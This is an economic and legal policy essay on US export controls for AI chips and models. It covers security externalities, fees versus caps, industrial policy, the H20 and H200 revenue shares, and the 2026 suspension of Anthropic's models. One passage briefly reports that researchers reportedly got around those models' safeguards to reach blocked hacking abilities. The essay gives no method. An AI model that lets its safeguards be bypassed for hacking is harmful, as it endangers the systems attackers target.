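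The other 25 points come from the exporting country's power to charge foreigners more, not from security. This is the kind of gain at other countries' expense that Bown warns against. The model also assumes that competition keeps prices close to costs. Nvidia already charges a large markup, so the security part is the better guide for its chips.

In a fuller version of the model, Alekseev and Lin suppose, for illustration, that 20 cents of every dollar China spends on American chips ends up with its military, while 10 cents' worth returns to American buyers inside electronics. A tax then raises costs for both groups. The figures count only what the military buys, directly or inside other products, so they leave out the benefit it gets if it downloads a free open-weight AI model trained by a Chinese company.

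The same research offers some support for free trade. In a simulated conflict between the United States and China, Alekseev and Lin find that subsidising a country's own defence production has about five times as much effect as restricting trade. Shipments through third countries halve the effect of trade restrictions, though cooperation among allies greatly increases it. A government that could cheaply offset the harm from sales by strengthening its own forces would have less reason to stop them.

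### How large and how likely the harm must be

If the controls cost $35 billion a year, Moore's figure for lost profit, and a war with China would cost the United States $10 trillion, then reducing the chance of war by 0.35 percentage points a year would justify the controls. If they cost only $2 billion a year, because Nvidia can sell most of the chips elsewhere, a reduction of 0.02 points would be enough.

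Alekseev and Lin infer from military spending that the United States values winning a conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual GDP, or roughly $75 trillion. They say this estimate is sensitive to their assumptions about weapons stockpiles. If it is right, a cost of $35 billion a year would be worth paying to raise the chance of winning by about 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so almost any restriction could be justified this way if officials were free to guess the probability.

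An official who justifies the controls by a small chance of a huge loss also has to count any chance that the controls cause one. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics research centre ICLE, points out that China has less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it already can't buy Taiwan's best chips. If the controls made an invasion even slightly more likely, that could outweigh their benefits.

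A better test is to ask how a chip sale would lead to military harm. According to Anthropic, a government that controls a model with a new ability, such as finding software flaws or directing drone swarms, could put it to military use within weeks. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to find and exploit flaws. Anthropic sells the model and wants tighter controls, but its example is much more specific than a general warning about Chinese technology.

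The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months in computing power would decide a war. It notes that the United States had better chips and weapons than Iran but couldn't make the Iranian government surrender or keep the Strait of Hormuz open. This is a good reason not to expect technology to guarantee victory. It is weaker evidence that a stronger Chinese military wouldn't harm the United States, and the externality argument requires only that it would be harmful.

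ICLE argues that whether the controls are justified depends heavily on how soon AI becomes militarily important. If that happens within two or three years, the controls could matter while China is still short of chips. If it takes ten years or more, China may have its own supply, and the controls may mainly have cost American companies sales. AI has become much better at finding software flaws since ICLE published its analysis in March 2025. This makes the shorter timetable more plausible and strengthens the case for controls now, but it doesn't justify keeping the same controls indefinitely.

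### A fee or a fixed limit

A government that accepts the externality argument still has to choose between limiting sales and charging for them. A fee equal to the harm would still allow sales worth more than the harm they cause. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that a fee and a limit work equally well when officials know everything they need to, but not when they are unsure.

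Suppose the first chip sold to China in a year brings the buyer and seller a joint gain of $25,000, and the gain per chip falls by $1,000 for every 100,000 chips sold. Officials can either cap sales at 500,000 chips or charge a fee of $20,000 per chip. If they have judged demand correctly, both policies result in sales of 500,000.

Now suppose demand is stronger or weaker than expected, so every chip is worth $4,000 more or less. Sales under the cap stay at 500,000. With the fee, companies buy 900,000 chips if demand is strong and only 100,000 if it is weak. Which policy works better depends on the harm:

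| Harm from another chip | Ideal sales if demand is strong or weak | Average loss with the cap | Average loss with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $20,000 | 900,000 or 100,000 | $800 million | none |
| $5,000 at first, rising by $3,000 per 100,000 chips | 600,000 or 400,000 | $200 million | $1.8 billion |

The loss is the value that society misses compared with the ideal number of sales. Weitzman's general result, adapted to this case, is:

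Advantage of a fee = variance of demand × (b − d) / (2 × b²)

Here b is how quickly the gain from another sale falls as sales increase, and d is how quickly the harm from another sale rises. A fee works better than a cap if b is larger than d, and worse if b is smaller.

It isn't clear which case describes AI chips. If China needed a certain number of chips to build a dangerous system, the harm would rise steeply near that number, and a cap would be safer. But the lag formula, which converts a compute ratio into months, suggests a steadier effect. If Chinese developers had 3 million H100e and American computing power stayed the same, another 500,000 would cut their lag by about 0.7 months and the next 500,000 by about 0.6. If military harm rose steadily as the lag shrank, a fee would look better.

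A more serious weakness of a fee is that the buyers willing to pay the most may also do the most harm. This matters less for many kinds of pollution, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it. But a fee on chips might deter a video-game company and not a state-funded military laboratory, so officials would still have to restrict some buyers directly.

A sliding fee could improve on both simple policies. In the second row of the table, a fee that started at $5,000 and rose by $3,000 for every 100,000 chips sold would lead to the ideal number of sales whether demand was strong or weak. But officials would have to know how the harm rises to set the fee, and free-market critics doubt they can. A ban requires less information. It is the right policy if even the first chip does more harm than good, and Alekseev and Lin describe it as a second-best choice when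 the ideal tax is very high and the government can't charge one.

American law also makes fees difficult. The Cato Institute points out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports from any state, although this may not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for processing a licence application. Congress could change the Act, but not the constitutional rule.

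The government's 25% share of H200 sales resembles a fee, but it is a percentage of revenue, so it doesn't vary with who buys the chip or how many chips China already has. American Action Forum's *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* argued that the earlier 15% charge on the H20 meant either that officials had overstated the security risk or that they were willing to ignore it. A third possibility is that the harm is real but moderate and the charge covers it. To defend the charge on that basis, officials would need to show how they matched it to the harm.

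Gresser (2025) argues in *'Export control' decisions ought to be made on 'national security' grounds* that the government shouldn't earn money from approving sales. An official who has to raise revenue might approve a dangerous sale. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fee in law and leaving security officials to decide who may buy.

### Whether free trade requires a free market in China

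Some supporters of the controls argue that free-trade principles don't apply to China because the state subsidises and directs so much of its economy. CNAS, for example, says the hope that Chinese developers will stay dependent on Nvidia assumes that customers in "Leninist dictatorships" behave like those in free-market democracies.

Free traders answer that a sale can benefit the seller whatever kind of government the buyer has. Nvidia earns the same profit on a chip whether the buyer's money comes from advertising or from a state grant, and a Chinese subsidy to chip buyers could increase its sales. Subsidies also cost Chinese taxpayers money. Moore expects China to waste much of its $47.5 billion state chip fund, because governments are bad investors. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) concludes that the United States won't win by adopting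 China's "techno-nationalism".

This answer works for the immediate gain from a sale, but not for predictions about what China will do later. China's policies weaken the claim that sales will keep the country dependent on US chips. A private company might want to keep buying Nvidia's chips because they are better, but Beijing can overrule it, as it did with the H200. Feith also notes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles although the United States had no comparable export controls on them.

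Subsidies make it harder to separate civilian sales from military ones, because the state influences both kinds of buyer. But that is a security argument, and subsidies alone don't make a chip sale dangerous. The same argument would apply to an unsubsidised company that had to share its technology with the army.

### The charge of inconsistency

Critics accuse some developers and investors of opposing regulation at home while asking the government to restrict sales abroad. In its March 2025 proposals, for example, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and supported keeping advanced chips from China.

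Feith answers that light regulation at home has never meant selling sensitive technology to hostile powers, and says of the Cold War, "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union." *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, also rejects the idea that supporters of free markets must let chipmakers sell to the highest bidder.

A developer can consistently hold the two positions if it supports the controls because of who would use the chips, since an American company and the Chinese army would use them differently. The positions conflict if it supports the controls because the technology itself is dangerous. A model that helps criminals break into hospitals harms third parties wherever its developer is based, so anyone who supports controls because of such risks should at least consider domestic rules.

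The same reasoning can apply to a developer's own products. American Action Forum reports that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 because of the models' hacking abilities. A company that supports controls on Nvidia's chips can't object in principle to controls on its own models, though it can argue that a particular restriction is unnecessary.

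Moore accuses Anthropic of self-interest rather than inconsistency. He compares it to an airline that asks the government to stop Boeing from selling aircraft to a foreign competitor. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. But it leaves out the possibility of military use. If the foreign airline might turn the aircraft into bombers, the government would have a good reason to stop the sale even if the American airline also benefited.

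Chipmakers face a similar charge of hypocrisy, because they appeal to free markets and also seek favourable terms from the government. Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* that Trump first demanded 20% of the revenue from Nvidia's H20 sales and accepted 15% after negotiating with Huang. Cato called the result "crony capitalism". Nvidia can reply that it would rather sell without paying, but the government didn't give it that choice. Accepting the deal doesn't prove hypocrisy, but Cato doesn't defend a market in which a chief executive negotiates with the president over how much to pay for permission to sell.

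Chip companies might oppose controls less if the public shared the cost. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes tax credits for companies that lose sales, so they can keep investing in research. The proposal has some logic, since the whole country benefits from any extra security while a few companies lose the sales. But Nvidia has found other customers for its chips, so its losses would be hard to measure. A free-market critic would also worry about companies lobbying for larger credits.

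None of this decides whether the controls are right. The gains from trade and the military risk can both be real even though Huang has an interest in selling chips and Anthropic has an interest in weaker competitors.

### Which free-market principles the controls break

The controls conflict with free trade across borders, but their effect on open competition at home and on limits on government discretion depends on their design.

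| Policy | Free trade across borders | Open competition at home | Limited discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chips above a published limit | conflicts | largely compatible | compatible |
| Case-by-case licences | conflicts, but allows some sales | depends on who gets a licence | conflicts |
| Fee fixed in law | conflicts, but allows some sales | largely compatible | compatible |
| Priority for American buyers | conflicts | conflicts | compatible if the rule is clear |
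| Payments negotiated with particular companies | conflicts, but allows some sales | conflicts | conflicts |

A ban on exporting chips above a published performance limit is largely compatible with open competition at home, but not fully, because it affects companies unequally. Nvidia loses more sales than a company that makes only weaker chips. Many neutral laws also affect companies unequally. A limit on exhaust fumes costs a truck maker more than a bicycle maker, but the government hasn't chosen a winner as long as the limit reflects the harm and applies to everyone.

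A rule giving American buyers priority is harder to defend on free-market grounds, because it decides which customers a chipmaker must serve first. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the government shouldn't direct Nvidia's production and should rely on market signals, with the existing security rules as a safeguard. It also argues that H200 exports don't necessarily reduce the supply of newer chips for Americans, since manufacturers face different constraints for each. Even if CSIS is wrong about supply, a shortage at home is an economic reason for the rule. The defence exception would cover the rule only if American buyers needed the chips for security.

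*Export Control as National Security Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that existing trade and financial rules already favour American companies, so security and free markets conflict only for people who believe the market was fair or neutral to begin with. That may be a reason to doubt American appeals to free trade, but the policies in the table still differ in practice.

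People who value free trade most should therefore prefer a narrow control, or a fee that lets some sales continue. Those who mainly distrust discretion by officials may prefer a published ban to negotiated licences, even though the ban stops more trade.

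## When export controls become industrial policy

An export control is a security measure when its purpose is to keep something from an adversary, and industrial policy when its purpose is to help companies at home. Many controls serve both purposes, and officials rarely admit to the commercial one. A control is more likely to be a security measure if officials would still want it without any gain to American companies, and if they would still object to a sale when somebody pays.

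A ban on selling chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory is a security control on both counts, because it would make sense even if every American company lost by it, and no payment would make the sale acceptable. Answering the two questions doesn't show whether a measure is wise. Subsidising a chip factory because the army needs its chips is still industrial policy, since the government gets the chips by helping the factory.

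### The 15% share of H20 sales

In August 2025 the government agreed to license the H20, the same chip it had restricted in April, in return for an expected 15% of the revenue. Trump called the chip obsolete, but if it had become harmless, the government could have licensed it without taking a share of the revenue. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) quotes Trump's explanation that he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something". Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, presented the deal as a model for other companies hoping to sell sensitive technology to China.

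The legal basis for the payments was weak, because federal law bans fees for export licences and the Constitution bans export taxes. A former official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority for the payments was "murky" even if they were side deals outside the licensing process.

The constitutional ban on export taxes does not cover user fees, which pay for a government service such as docking at a public port. A tax scholar told Fortune he couldn't see how anyone could call the chip payments user fees. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, even though Congress had approved it (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*). The government's best defence was that H20s travel to China directly from Taiwan rather than from the United States.

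Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licences by late August, according to a filing quoted by Capital Brief. Sales after that were roughly $60 million, 15% of which would be about $9 million.

### The 25% share of H200 sales

For the H200, the administration replaced the informal understanding with a tariff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January 2026 rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. When the chips enter the United States, the importer pays a 25% tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation the day before the rule took effect.

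The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and government, plus any other use the commerce secretary approves. Nearly all the chips still subject to the tariff are headed abroad. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but this tariff allows no refunds, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*.

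The government earned little at first. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had shipped. The tariff on the following quarter's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales would be about $600 million if it applied to the full selling price.

Trump based the tariff on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted that adjusting imports can include charging duties. But the H200s bound for China enter the United States only because BIS requires it, so critics can argue that the government arranged the imports in order to tax them. The timing also looks awkward because Trump announced the H200 deal in early December 2025, before he had the report on imports that justified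 the tariff. The commerce secretary sent him that report on 22 December, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

Defenders can reply that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips in the United States. The Congressional Research Service considers the question debatable and knows of no court decision on how far the ban on licence fees extends, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a tariff collected under another law.

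The administration may have weakened its position on the constitutional ban on export taxes by using a tariff. H200s, unlike H20s, are shipped to China from the United States, and Dong argues that a charge on a compulsory step in exporting is in substance a tax on exports.

Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group, thinks many others could sue, including Chinese chipmakers, American AI developers whose Chinese rivals get the chips, and states that would collect less tax from Nvidia. Much of her argument depends on showing that the government granted the licences because of the payments. The Congressional Research Service is less certain that anyone qualifies to sue. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

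The testing requirement has a security purpose, since a laboratory can check that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims, but a laboratory in Taiwan could do that too. Shipping the chips across the Pacific and back mainly helps the government collect its money.

### Priority for American buyers

Exporters using the January rule must promise not to delay American orders and certify that a sale to China won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The Bureau of Industry and Security said these conditions were needed partly to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

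These conditions are industrial policy by the test above, because BIS would have no reason to protect American buyers' orders if extra chips did those buyers no good. They protect an advertising company's order as much as the Pentagon's. But if the government's aim is the largest possible lead in AI, supplying American developers is as useful as withholding chips from Chinese ones, and security policy becomes almost indistinguishable from industrial policy. A security official with that aim has a reason to support nearly anything that helps American AI companies.

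BIS can't have read the condition strictly. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill throughout 2026, yet the Commerce Department approved almost 900,000 chips for China. The rule allows for "normal lead times", so officials can decide that a waiting customer hasn't been delayed.

The GAIN AI Act, proposed by Republican senator Jim Banks, would have put a similar priority into law by requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. A month later, BIS wrote its own version of the requirement into the H200 rule.

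Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill, while Nvidia and the White House opposed it. The companies' positions were largely what one would expect, since the bill favours buyers of chips at a seller's expense. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic supporter, said the bill would keep small companies and start-ups from having to wait behind Chinese technology giants.

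### Subsidies, the Intel stake and AI exports

Bown and Wang (2024) describe the CHIPS Act as a primary tool of American industrial policy for semiconductors, and say governments increasingly also use export controls, investment screening and even merger reviews. The Act has its own control, which bars companies that accept its grants from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

In August 2025, the same month as the H20 deal, the government turned grants it had promised Intel into shares. It received about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, most of it unpaid CHIPS Act money. Intel has military value as the main American company able to make advanced processors at home. But the government now licenses exports by a company it partly owns and by that company's competitors, Nvidia and AMD. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could decide how far officials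 may consider revenue or ownership stakes when they rule on exports.

The January tariff may also lead to a broader chip tariff. Thompson Hine, a law firm, describes plans for one with better terms for companies that invest in American production, which would plainly be industrial policy.

Lawfare published an argument for openly pairing stricter export controls with an equally ambitious industrial policy. This would at least separate industrial aims from security aims, because Congress would vote on the subsidies and BIS could judge exports on security alone.

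In July 2025, an executive order on exporting American AI told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans and guarantees. The programme includes no security controls. A critical essay in Phenomenal World (2025) describes it as a change of priority, from protecting the American advantage in GPUs to exploiting it abroad.

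The November 2026 rule combines export controls with export promotion by exempting American-owned recipients from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The exemption has a security justification, because BIS can supervise American companies more easily. But it also gives Amazon and Microsoft an advantage over Singaporean cloud companies that want the same chips. A rule designed only for security might exempt any operator that accepted equally strict inspection.

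### Controls as a bargaining counter

In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to businesses in which they held at least a 50% stake. Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths the next month. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, each government suspended its measure for a year. Trump announced the H200 sales in December. Washington and Beijing had negotiated the licensing arrangement, according to a Reuters report in Republic World.

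An export control doesn't become industrial policy just because a government trades it away. A government might sensibly give up a small security benefit for a larger one, such as access to the rare earth magnets used in missiles and fighter aircraft. Trading the control for commercial orders is closer to selling it. The deal that suspended the September rule also included Chinese purchases of American soybeans, so outsiders can't tell which benefit led the United States to suspend the rule.

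### The controls reach an AI developer

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered all foreign nationals, even those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't identify foreign users quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

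Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Researchers had reportedly used it to reach hacking abilities that Anthropic had blocked. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that by that standard, no leading developer could release a new model.

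The letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. The letter also departed from BIS's long-standing advice on remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

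On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) puts their number at more than 100 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

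The order looks like a security measure, because it hurt a leading American company and its American customers. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests officials were worried about hacking in general. Anthropic paid no money, and its promises, unlike a payment to the Treasury, could reduce the danger.

There is some reason for suspicion, however. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department published no criteria for its June decision, so outsiders could not check whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

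A developer that favours export controls can't count on officials using their discretion only against other companies. Anthropic had campaigned for tight controls on chips, but the department used the same kind of letter against it as BIS had used against Nvidia over the H20. Such a letter needs no published limit and can take effect at once. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Nvidia could have made much the same argument about its chips in April 2025.

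The order may also have damaged the AI export programme. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the French president warned that Europe couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. The paper compares the episode to satellite navigation, where Washington's ability to deny GPS signals led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

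### Whether weakening a rival pays

In a market with few sellers, a government can raise a domestic company's profits by raising a foreign rival's costs. Suppose an American and a Chinese company sell the same product, each chooses how much to sell given what the other sells, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units sold. If both spend $30 to make a unit, each sells 30 units at $60 and makes a profit of $900.

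Now suppose a control doubles the Chinese company's cost to $60. The American company sells 40 units, the Chinese company sells 10, and the price rises to $70. The American company's profit rises to $1,600, while the Chinese company's falls to $100. Buyers lose $550 because they pay more and buy less. Even if every buyer is American, the United States gains $150, though the world loses $650. But a control on chips also reduces Nvidia's sales, and its lost profit could easily be larger than that $150.

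Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, ask a broader question: can a country raise its national income by making foreign producers less productive? Profits are always zero in their model, so any gain comes through wages. If sabotage makes foreign chips only slightly more expensive, Americans keep importing them and pay more. If foreign producers can no longer compete at all, production moves to the United States. American wages then rise relative to foreign ones, which makes other imports cheaper for Americans. Against this gain the country must set the higher cost of making the chips at home:

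Cost = ln(1 + d / (1 − m)) / (s − 1)

Here m is the share of American chip spending that goes to imports, d is the share that sabotage moves from imports to American producers, and s measures how easily buyers switch between the two. The paper uses 57% for m and 3.22 for s. If all imports stop, d is also 57%, and the cost is 0.38% of national income for every 1% of spending that goes to chips.

The gain in their formula depends on how strongly trade responds to prices. For every 1% of spending, it is about 0.75% if the response is weak and 0.42% if it is strong. Chips make up about 0.5% of consumption, so the net benefit is roughly 0.02% to 0.19% of national income. The country loses if the sabotage is less complete. The formula turns positive only when about 70% of imported chips have been replaced in the more favourable case, and about 97% in the less favourable case.

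These results give little reason to think that controls on China would enrich the United States. The model treats all foreign countries as one, but most of the best chips come from Taiwan, which the US government isn't trying to weaken. Liu and colleagues put China's share of the world chip market at 22%. If China supplied the same share of American imports, replacing all of its chips would fall far short of 70%. The model also leaves out retaliation.

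It also leaves out the rival's efforts to recover. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule on exports with Chinese military uses, comparing goods the rule covered with goods it narrowly excluded. Affected Chinese companies imported less, but raised research spending by 49% and patenting by 41%. More patents don't necessarily mean better products, though, and advanced chips are unusually hard to replace.

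Exporters in other countries can also take the business that US firms lose. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) find in *Throwing sand on the chips* that after the US imposed controls on China, US chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. A control that shifts Chinese orders to suppliers in other countries fails as industrial policy and may also fail as a security measure.

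### Competition among American developers

Industrial policy works against competition when it protects a few companies from everyone else. A control on a foreign rival does less harm to customers if several domestic companies still compete. In the example above, with every company's costs at $30, removing the Chinese rival raises the price as follows:

| American companies | Price with a Chinese rival | Price without one | Increase |
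|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $75.00 | 25% |
| 2 | $52.50 | $60.00 | 14% |
| 5 | $42.86 | $45.00 | 5% |

This supports the view that chip controls can preserve healthy competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and a ban on selling chips to China doesn't favor any of them. It may also help smaller American developers if they would otherwise face Chinese competitors willing to sell at a loss. But some American start-ups build their products on Chinese open-weight models, so a delay to the next Chinese release leaves them fewer good options.

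Measures that require officials to choose among American companies pose the greater danger of entrenchment. During the June episode, organisations on the approved list could use Mythos 5 while others waited. Bove reports that Anthropic then promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on industry standards for rating ways around a model's safeguards. Such standards could make everyone safer, but they could also favour companies with large security teams and burden a start-up that had no part in writing them.

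Companies have lobbied hard over export-control decisions. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic spent much of June 2026 meeting officials to argue for its models. Neither case proves that lobbying decided the outcome, because Trump had also met Xi before he allowed H200 sales, and Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards before the department lifted the controls. But a chief executive who can reach the president or the commerce secretary has an advantage over smaller competitors without that access.

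### China's use of the same tools

China uses most of the same measures, often on a larger scale:

| Tool | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | AI chips, chipmaking tools and, for 18 days, two AI models | gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets |
| Import measures | 25% tariff on advanced chips bound for other countries | case-by-case approval of H200 imports |
| Subsidies | $52 billion under the CHIPS Act | an estimated $150 billion by 2025 |
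| State ownership | about 10% of Intel | a stake in SMIC, and a state fund's investment in DeepSeek |
| Preference for domestic companies | American buyers come first for some chips | new chip factories must buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers |

Beijing is more open about wanting to help its own companies. The equipment quota would have no point unless it helped Chinese toolmakers. Beijing's limits on the H200 are harder to classify. They keep most of ByteDance's and Tencent's allowances, which James puts at up to about 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. This protects Huawei's sales, but it also keeps Chinese data centres from depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. An American official could similarly defend the Intel stake as a way to reduce dependence on Taiwan.

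Beijing could extend its controls to AI models too. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that governments that treat Chinese open-weight models as a backup in case the US cuts off access would be vulnerable if China restricted later ones. They could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind with each new release.
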